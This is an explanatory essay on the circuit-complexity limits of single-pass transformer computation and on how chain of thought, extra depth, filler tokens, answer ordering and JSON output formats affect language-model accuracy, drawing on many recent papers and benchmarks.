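The theorem no longer applies once a model can read its own earlier output. With a chain of thought whose length may grow as a power of n, transformers can solve every problem in P. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit this result mainly to Feng and colleagues (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), and Li and colleagues (2024). For a flight question, the model could list the cities reachable from the starting city in one flight, then the cities reachable from those, and stop when no new ones appear.

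A short chain is not enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that a transformer which writes only about log n steps is still confined to TC⁰. Counting the possible chains explains why. With a vocabulary of k tokens there are

k^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ k)

chains of log₂ n tokens. Since k is fixed, this is a fixed power of n, so a circuit can examine all the chains at the same time and pick the one the model would have written. In this theory, a model gains nothing by opening with a few words such as "There is no record of" before it gives its verdict.

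Taking a majority vote among many short attempts does not help either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about a graph in which a starting point is connected to exactly one of two targets, so guessing scores 50%. If TC⁰ does not contain L, one chain of thought of polynomial length can solve them all, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than 50% plus an amount that vanishes as the graph grows. The vote is a threshold gate, so adding it leaves the whole procedure in TC⁰.

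Amiri and colleagues calculated how long a chain of written steps has to be. They used a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to only one position, which let them prove limits without relying on unproven conjectures. For parity, multiplication, finding a median and reachability in a graph, the chain has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

### More layers

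A model could also have more layers for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the graph's size to solve connectivity. Their construction repeatedly doubles the length of the trips it covers. Let R(i, j, r) mean that the model has found a trip from i to j after r rounds. Then

- R(i, j, 0) is true if there is a direct connection from i to j, or if i and j are the same;
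- R(i, j, r + 1) is true if, for some k, both R(i, k, r) and R(k, j, r) are true.

After r rounds, the model has found every path of up to 2^r steps, so ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 steps. Each round uses two layers. Another 17 layers prepare the input and one reads off the answer, so the model needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph with n points, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times, and some versions can vary the number of repetitions. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and reports one comparison in which a 12-layer block used twice scored higher on math word problems than 24 separate layers (34.3 against 29.3), although it was worse at predicting ordinary text. According to the theory, looping gets a model out of TC⁰ only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. A model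 that always runs its block twice stays within TC⁰ because its depth is still fixed.

### Filler tokens

Adding a long row of dots to the question before the model answers allows more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence, as with any longer prompt. The dots don't depend on what the model has worked out so far, so unlike a written step, they cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer.

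Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Without filler, a transformer may be unable to solve all of these problems, so filler can be useful. In the proof, each filler token represents one combination of input positions. With n^k filler tokens for an input of length n, the model can check every combination of k positions at once.

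Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that this result holds for different kinds of attention and different vector sizes, but that numerical precision matters. If the number of bits per value stays constant as the text gets longer, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no general threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot even decide whether most of the bits in a string are ones. Real models use a constant number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so this stricter limit is arguably more realistic for very long inputs. The next section covers how much trained models gain from filler in practice.

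### The flight questions need two steps

The limits above are asymptotic, meaning they apply once the input is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve the same problems easily on small inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that their claim holds only above some level of difficulty. Neither paper works out whether the test questions are above that level. An asymptotic theorem cannot rule out success on any finite set of questions, because a large enough circuit can store the answers.

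In the published example, about a trip from B to E, the twelve flights are as follows, sorted by the half of the map they belong to:

- B→F, B→M, F→K, F→D, M→J, M→I
- N→H, N→G, H→A, H→E, G→L, G→C

No trip on this map has more than two flights. B has no direct flight to E, so a trip would need one stopover, in a city with a flight from B and a flight to E. No city has both. A circuit with two levels of gates can check all twelve possible stopovers at the same time, using an AND gate for each one and an OR gate to combine the results. The other questions use the same map, so none needs more than two levels.

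A transformer could also work backward from E. Attention is well suited to finding the flight that ends in E and copying its starting city, H. In a later layer, the model could find the flight that ends in H, copy its starting city, N, and compare it with B. It would probably need only a few more layers to turn the sentences of the prompt into a usable list.

Merrill and Sabharwal's general construction would handle any map of 14 cities, however long the trips. They state that d layers are enough for graphs with up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, so 28 layers are enough for 16 points. Their exact count for 14 cities is 26 layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80.

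However, the construction makes special assumptions. The graph must be given as a 14-by-14 table of zeros and ones (196 tokens), followed by 14³ = 2,744 filler tokens. The start and destination are each written as a repeated symbol, with the number of repeats giving the city's number. Some attention heads must also attend to later positions, which the heads in a standard chat model cannot do. The construction therefore does not prove that GPT-4 could have handled every 14-city map in one pass. Two lookups and a comparison are enough to answer the flight questions.

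### The prime and senator questions are parallel searches

Trial division of a number below 20,000 involves at most 34 primes, and a circuit can try them all at once. Long division is itself serial, but a sum can replace it. The remainders of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 after division by 7 are 4, 6, 2, 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the digits of 10733 gives

1×4 + 0×6 + 7×2 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 30,

and 10733 is divisible by 7 only if 30 is. It is not.

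This makes possible a circuit with only three levels of gates. For numbers below 20,000, the sum for each prime p is less than 37p, so it can equal at most 37 multiples of p, counting zero. The first level has a pair of threshold gates for each multiple, one testing whether the sum is at least that multiple and the other whether it is at most that multiple. (Connecting an input to a gate several times multiplies it.) The second level combines each pair with an AND, and the third joins all the results with an OR. The circuit needs at most 1,258 pairs to classify every number in Zhang and colleagues' range. A model could also memorize the 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, which is a small number of facts for a network with billions of parameters.

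A transformer has other ways to get remainders. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a seven-layer transformer can divide one whole number by another, but their method counts token positions, so the number being divided cannot be larger than its position in the text. To divide 10733 this way, a model would need a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues expected that a transformer could not answer the senator questions in one step, but they offer no complexity argument for this. The theory they cite is about primality and connectivity. A circuit that stored every senator's record could compare all the records with the question at once and combine the results with an OR.

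A trained model may not store its knowledge in a way that lets it find the answer in a single forward pass. For instance, it may be able to recall a senator's college only after the senator's name has appeared in the text. Writing down some candidates first would then help because of how the model learned its facts, not because of the number of steps the problem requires.

For all three sets, then, "cannot compute" should read "has not learned to compute". The second premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that the question needs more computation than this particular model carries out before its first token. This weaker premise is enough for the rest of the explanation, but it is an empirical claim about each model and each type of question, and it may be false for a newer model with the same number of layers.

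### Where the strict limit applies

A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ in a single forward pass for inputs of every length. If TC⁰ is smaller than L, any such transformer will fail on some sufficiently large connectivity problem. For P-complete problems, even depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is not enough unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel machines can solve quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations among these P-complete problems.

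At least one limit does not depend on a conjecture. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that the permanent lies outside the version of TC⁰ with the strictest rule for constructing the circuits. The padded transformers in their later paper can solve exactly the problems in that version, so none of them can compute permanents of every size in one forward pass.

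It is difficult to say at what size a real model would reach such a limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact figure for a simplified transformer. With L layers, it can handle every graph in which connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. If its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph where two connected points are 3^L + 1 steps apart. The reach triples with each layer because attention multiplies three copies of the previous layer's output. Two layers reach 9 steps and three reach 27. At 80 layers the number has 39 digits, so a graph that exceeded the limit would be far too large to fit in the model's input.

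### What models learn when trained on connectivity

A model can have enough layers for a problem and still not learn to solve it. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. On new graphs of the same kind, the models classified every pair of points correctly in almost every graph. But they did so for almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, even though points in the same chain are at most nine steps apart, which is within the reach of two layers.

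The simplified model provides an explanation. In random graphs, two points that both have many connections usually have a path between them, so counting connections is a good shortcut. Tracing the path is more reliable but works only within the model's reach. When many connected pairs in the training data are farther apart than this, the model can get them right only by using the shortcut, so training strengthens it. After Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the model's reach, both simplified and standard transformers learned to trace paths.

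The map in the flight questions consists of two separate parts of the same shape, as did the chains on which the shortcut failed. GPT-4 may have relied on a similar surface feature when it invented connections between the two halves, but nobody has tested this.

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether one point could be reached from another in one-way graphs of 5 to 35 points. The models performed at chance on all but very small graphs when they had to answer directly, but were perfect at every size tested when they first wrote out a full search. The input format may explain some of the contrast with the near-perfect scores on random graphs. Ye and colleagues supplied each graph as a table with one row per point, whereas Amiri and colleagues listed the connections one by one, which is closer to a list of flights.

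On a related task, the results of training came close to what theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal gave models a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined result after each one. They measured the longest sequence on which a model was still at least 95% accurate. According to the line they fitted, a 6-layer model could handle about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer model about 310. Lengthening the vectors helped much less. In 6-layer models, making them eight times longer added about 22 rearrangements.

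Parity is in TC⁰, but transformers have difficulty learning it. Three levels of threshold gates can compute it, yet trained transformers do badly on long strings unless they write down intermediate results. Following earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, meaning that changing any single bit of the string changes the correct answer. A transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin the result, and ordinary training rarely finds them. In an experiment with strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded when they wrote down the running parity after every one, two or three bits. Writing dots instead helped much less.

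Models do not automatically learn to write useful steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that was rewarded only for naming the correct end of a chain. If enough training examples started near the end, the model learned to follow the chain one point at a time, and this also worked on longer chains than it had trained on. If such examples were too rare, its behavior barely changed, even after a training time that grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

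## How much models work out before the first visible word

Researchers test how much a particular model computes before its first token by making it answer immediately. Yes/no questions work poorly for this because a model that always gives the same answer can get almost any score, depending on how many questions have that answer. Problems with many possible answers work better because a model that computes nothing will almost never guess that an arithmetic expression equals 2,034.

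### Immediate answers to mathematics problems

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, compared 17 models on two sets of such problems. The first set consists of computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. Working from the inside, −35 × 23 is −805, dividing by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and 133 − (−1,901) is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to run in order. Only 77 − −56 = 133 can run alongside the others.

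The second set contains 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of those problems and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. That suggests it had memorized the answers.

The prompt told the model to give only a number and showed it ten solved examples in the same format. For Claude models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply, which means he wrote its first word, "Answer:", and the model had to continue from there. One variant of the prompt gave the problem several times, and another added filler after it by counting ("1 2 3" and so on). The table shows the share of correct answers for seven of the models. For arithmetic, the problem appeared ten times or the filler counted to 100. For the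 competition problems, it appeared five times or the filler counted to 300.

| Model | Arithmetic | Repeated | Filler | Competition | Repeated | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
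| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% |

GPT-4, the model that called 10733 composite, solved about one in ten of the arithmetic problems without writing anything down, so the second premise holds for nearly all of its calculations of this length. Opus 4.5 solved almost half of the arithmetic problems this way. On the competition problems, it solved 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, twice as many as when it answered immediately.

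How hard a problem is for people only roughly predicted whether the model could solve it. With the problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105) but failed to count the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11 (there are eight).

### Models that reason when told not to

Language models sometimes write out steps even when told to give only the final answer, without any working. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave this instruction to 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On grade-school word problems, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of those long replies contained a step toward the answer. When the prompt did not mention working, practically every reply was long.

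The researchers then prefilled the opening of the answer and stopped the model 16 tokens later. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, had reasoned in most of its answers when asked to answer directly, even with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, "Let's think step by step" therefore seemed to add only 2.7 percentage points to its accuracy compared with those answers, but it added 16.0 points compared with the prefilled answers.

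The odds of a long reply also rose by about 11% for each ten-point increase in a question's difficulty. This weakens the first premise for recent models, because they are more likely to write something out when an early answer would be most harmful. However, these problems ask for a number, and yes/no questions more strongly encourage a model to begin with its answer.

The same habit makes some high scores hard to interpret. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Greenblatt's type of arithmetic problem to 13 models. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, close to Greenblatt's figure. Opus 4.6 scored 61.7%, rising to 91.7% with filler, and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without filler. But the developers of the last two models do not allow prefilling, so the researchers could only discard replies that contained reasoning. Models reason more on hard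 problems, so the remaining replies tend to be about easier ones.

When Opus 4.5 wrote its own filler and nothing prevented it from reasoning, it reasoned in 61% of its replies and scored 67% on the rest, compared with 57% to 58% with prefilling. Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its replies, so its 91.7% score covers only a small and probably easy part of the set.

Discarded replies can't explain GPT-5.5's score, because its small margin of error implies that the researchers kept most of its replies. Either GPT-5.5 can evaluate these expressions without writing anything, or it reasoned and the interface did not return the reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) mentions the second possibility as a small risk in tests of Gemini 3 Pro in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. GPT-5.2 scored only 23.2% on the same expressions as GPT-5.5, which makes hidden reasoning a serious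 possibility for GPT-5.5.

### Chains of facts and graph search

In a two-hop question, the model has to recall one fact in order to look up another. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", it must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt found that GPT-4, answering immediately, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. At four hops, every model was at or near chance.

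Models do better when they can recall the facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. A harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead). Here the model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

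How the model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. Without writing out their reasoning, they could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on facts and graphs with reasoning off. The main comparison used versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. These models correctly followed chains of two real facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, even though they knew each fact separately. When the prompt listed the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, they correctly followed every chain of two facts and at least 94% of chains of three.

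The memory results support the previous section's suggestion that a model may be able to recall a senator's college only after the senator's name appears in the text.

The models did much worse on random graphs of 50 to 60 points. Given a list of connections, they named a direct neighbor of a point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. They were close to chance at judging whether a given point lay exactly three steps away.

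The difference probably comes from branching. Each point in these graphs has about three connections, and the model also has to rule out points that are closer than the question asks for. A chain of facts has only one way forward. Zhang and colleagues' flight map is more like a chain if the model works backward, because no city has more than one incoming flight. So recent open models could probably answer many of the flight questions immediately, but nobody seems to have tested this. There also seems to be no comparable measurement for prime numbers with reasoning off.

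### Gains from filler and repetition

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes three early experiments with filler, which had discouraging results. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the chain of thought of commercial models with dots and saw no benefit. Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with special pause tokens, which helped when used from the start of training but gave mixed results when added only at the end. Pfau and colleagues (2024) taught small transformers to use filler, but only by training them on a specific task with worked steps that could run in parallel.

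In Greenblatt's table, some later models benefit without such training. Repeating the problem raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score from 46.8% to 59.8%, and either method raised its score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. One extra copy produced most of the arithmetic gain, and going from ten copies to forty added nothing. GPT-4 gained nothing from either method. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

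Greenblatt also checked whether the instructions alone could explain the gain. When told to expect filler but given none, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% on the competition problems, almost the same as with neither the instructions nor the filler. When given filler without an explanation of its purpose, it scored 50.4%. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting.

The difference between older and newer models has exceptions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler improved fairly small open models by up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions without special training. Filler can also lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic when Greenblatt added it. Baherwani and colleagues found that a list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model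 wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format.

### What happens at the filler positions

As the previous section explained, a longer prompt allows more parallel work but no more serial steps. It is surprising, then, that one of the largest gains came on a serial task. Brauer and colleagues gave models small systems of equations, such as

ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?

with further equations in between. The steps are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, and each depends on the one before. Twenty-five to several hundred filler items could raise accuracy substantially, with DeepSeek V3 going from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%.

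The researchers applied the final output step to vectors from the middle layers to see which token each vector would favor if the model stopped there. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through successive layers with or without filler. Without filler, they all appeared at the position just before the answer, while with filler they were spread across many positions. DeepSeek V3 therefore had enough layers for the whole chain without filler, and the filler seems to have made the existing computation more reliable without making it longer.

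In another task, the models had to add two recalled facts. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, it had usually recalled both facts but failed to add them, since the facts were still visible at the filler positions and their sum was not.

The researchers then tested whether the answer depends on these values. They took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, and copied the stored results at the filler positions from one problem into the other. DeepSeek V3's answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it gave the other problem's answer. So the model uses what it stores there but does not rely on it completely.

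This can't be the whole explanation, however. Filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have used the blocked positions to work on the question. The improvement may have come from a change in the position of the answer or in how the model spread its attention.

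A left-to-right model processes the first words of a question before it has seen the last ones. Repeating the problem, unlike adding filler, lets the model process those first words again with the whole question available. A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed this as an explanation for why repetition helps. It would fit the finding that weaker models benefit more from repetition than from filler, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Greenblatt also leaves open whether the gains on competition problems go beyond better arithmetic.

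### When the first visible word follows hidden reasoning

Products usually hide or fold away the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its visible reply. If x is the question and r₁ to rₘ are the reasoning tokens, the probability of the first visible word y₁ is

p(y₁ | x, r₁, …, rₘ)

and no longer p(y₁ | x). After 500 tokens of reasoning, a "No" at the top of the reply is the 501st token the model has generated. The reply can look exactly like GPT-4's reply about 10733, so a reader can no longer tell from the visible text whether the model answered first. The model may still fix its answer early within the hidden reasoning, which a later section takes up.

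Nobody seems to have rerun Zhang and colleagues' three sets with the same model's reasoning phase on and off. The closest comparison, *HalluWorld* (2026), found mixed results when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on questions about a described world, with known correct answers. When the answer could be read off the description, reasoning cut Sonnet's rate of false answers from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. When the models had to work out what would happen next, reasoning raised Sonnet's rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. One possible reason is that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state and build on it. The flight questions belong to the first kind, because the prompt lists every flight.

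Reasoning models still invent connections in graphs. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) asked such models whether they could color the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a color. Some added a connection that was not in the prompt and then wrongly said the coloring was impossible. This resembles the invented flights of 2023, except that here the model can make the false claim before its verdict. Many other replies included an invented connection but did not reach this wrong verdict, sometimes because the model noticed and corrected the error.

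Many products still answer without a reasoning phase. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. But of the 45 models that *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested in July 2026, 19 had no reasoning mode, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Whether the other 26 reasoned when a request didn't mention reasoning depended on the provider. Ariel and colleagues also describe "decision models", which score a fixed list of options in a single pass and return no text. These models answer without written reasoning, but they also give no explanation that could defend a mistake.

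### When a wrong token beats an available answer

A model can also go wrong at the first token on questions that require no calculation. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied short factual questions on which a model may give the right answer substantial probability and still write a wrong one. In one example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the right answer a total probability of about 0.50, split among "Saint" (0.244), "St" (0.115) and "C" (0.131), which begins another accepted name. But greedy decoding picked "Mos", because it was the likeliest single token at 0.312.

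To measure this, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted form of the answer:

P = Σ p(v | question), for all such tokens v.

The study counted a wrong reply as a "commitment failure" if P was at least 0.2. It tested nine Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions each. Commitment failures made up 16% of the wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B.

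These figures overstate how often the model had the right answer available. In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the first token fit the right answer and the error came later, as when the model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Most of the probability on "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine" from the start. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, make up 1,137 of the 19,999 wrong answers, or about 6%.

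Split spellings explain only some of the clear failures. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most likely correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the clear failures and 0.78 in correct replies that also had a P of at least 0.2. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a correct token cannot have more than half the probability if a wrong token is more likely. The larger models hardly split the probability between spellings. In Llama 3.1 70B, one spelling held 99% of the right answer's probability on average, and the wrong token had 1.45 times as much as all the correct spellings together, so pooling the spellings would not have helped in a typical case.

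Yeom and colleagues attribute the larger models' failures to instruction training, which makes the models more decisive whether they are right or wrong. In the clear failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In models without that training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

This is unlikely to be what happened with GPT-4 and the prime numbers. "Yes" and "No" have few alternative spellings, so little of either answer's probability would be split among them. And if the correct answer had often been a close second, random sampling would have picked it fairly often, but GPT-4's error rate hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature.

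## Answer first or reasoning first: effects on accuracy

If a question needs more computation than a model does before its first token, putting the answer before the reasoning should lower accuracy. A fair test changes only the order of the answer and the reasoning, and keeps the question, model and requested content the same.

Let x be the prompt, r the reasoning and a the answer. In a reasoning-first reply, the model writes r with probability p(r | x) and then a with probability p(a | x, r). In an answer-first reply, it writes a with probability p(a | x) and then r with probability p(r | x, a). The order effect is reasoning-first accuracy minus answer-first accuracy.

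Asking a model for its reasoning after its answer can change the answer only through the wording of the prompt, so accuracy should be about the same as when the model gives no explanation. Researchers comparing the two orders can keep the request the same, but they can't match the reasoning exactly, because the model writes its own, and reasoning written after a wrong answer will usually differ from reasoning written before it.

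### The same examples with the answer moved forward

Wei and colleagues made this comparison with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They began each prompt with a few solved examples for the model to imitate. The examples gave only the answer, the answer followed by the reasoning, or the reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of their nine tasks.

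| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MAWPS (simpler word problems) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Join the last letters of a name | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

In the coin task, a coin starts heads up and each of two people either flips it or leaves it alone. In the last task, the correct answer for "Lady Gaga" is "ya". On the four tasks not shown, the first two columns differed by at most 2.5 points.

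Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples work only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. They moved the reasoning after the answer, which left the same sentences in the prompt. The examples then helped very little, so most of the benefit must depend on the model having its own steps in the context when it answers. Extra tokens alone did not help either. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K and 50.7% on the coin task.

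The coin task is parity with only two inputs, which a single forward pass can compute, so LaMDA's score of 50% reflects what the model had learned.

An undated blog post, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, repeats the experiment on GSM8K with two newer models. GPT-4.1 scored 94.9% when it reasoned first and 48.8% when it answered first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.1% and 64.0%. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the reasoning-first scores barely changed (94.8% and 96.2%), apparently because both models still wrote out their steps. Without the answer-first condition, these models would have seemed not to need written reasoning for such problems anymore. The exact figures are less certain because the post says GPT-4.1's score with dots rose from 27% to 63% after a change to the prompt, but its table gives 47.1%.

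*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) also found that left-to-right models become much less accurate when the prompt asks for the answer first, unlike diffusion models, which can settle on the answer after the reasoning even when the answer comes first in the text.

### The car wash puzzle

A person wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not give this answer in any of 20 attempts without special instructions.

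In an earlier experiment, Heejin Jo raised the model's score to 85% with STAR, a template that tells the model to go through the situation, task, action and result. Jo then tested the template on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). When STAR was the main instruction in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 attempts and in all 100 attempts of a second run. Jo also tested STAR inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching product. That prompt contained the same four steps but was more than 60 lines long, and the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

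Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" and "Point first" for making the model give its conclusion before going through the template. In the best example, the reply began "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four steps, noted that the car has to be driven there, and ended by telling the user to drive. This reply came from a separate manual test and was not one of the 40 counted attempts.

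The counted attempts fit the explanation less well. If the model had only answered too early, the steps that followed should often have revealed the problem, as they did in the manual test. But with the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of these were among the six that Jo counted as correct. In the other five, the model may have reached this fact too late to change its answer.

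The long prompt also differed from the short one in many other ways. It gave the model the role of a job candidate, supplied a work history and asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. The full instruction, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", does not clearly tell the model to state its conclusion first. Since the two profiles led to different scores under the same instructions, something other than the order must also have affected the scores. Repeating one question 20 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer others. A better test would keep the long prompt and change only the instruction about order.

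The puzzle requires little serial computation. The model has to retrieve one unstated fact, and writing down the task ("get the car washed") probably makes that easier.

### Answer fields in structured output

Software often needs a model's reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores values in named fields. If the "answer" field comes before the "reason" field, the model has to answer first, even if the developer didn't intend that.

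*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of getting models to give a reason and an answer in JSON. One was OpenAI's JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON. On the task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every JSON-mode reply, and it did much worse than when the prompt alone asked for JSON.

On classification tasks, however, in which the model chooses from a list of categories, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved considerably with JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by limiting the possible answers.

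Many of the other losses in the study are unrelated to order. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on GSM8K when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23% when it also specified the fields. The paper's table of parsing errors shows that about 60% of the model's JSON replies to these problems could not be read properly, which could account for most of the drop.

Later work has disputed how general the damage is. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan's own results depended on the model and the difficulty of the problems. On grade-school problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by no more than four points in any of four models. On the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, it did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 62% to 34%.

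A required format can reduce accuracy even when it puts the reasoning first. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) put a reasoning field before the answer field and tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. When the prompt asked for a format but no software enforced it, every model scored lower on average than in free text, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. The answer's position cannot have caused this loss, because the answer already came last. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

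A model answering in free text does not always reason before it commits to an answer. When Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano answered logic puzzles freely, it often began with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. Requiring JSON prevented this by making the model write its reasoning in a separate field first, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points.

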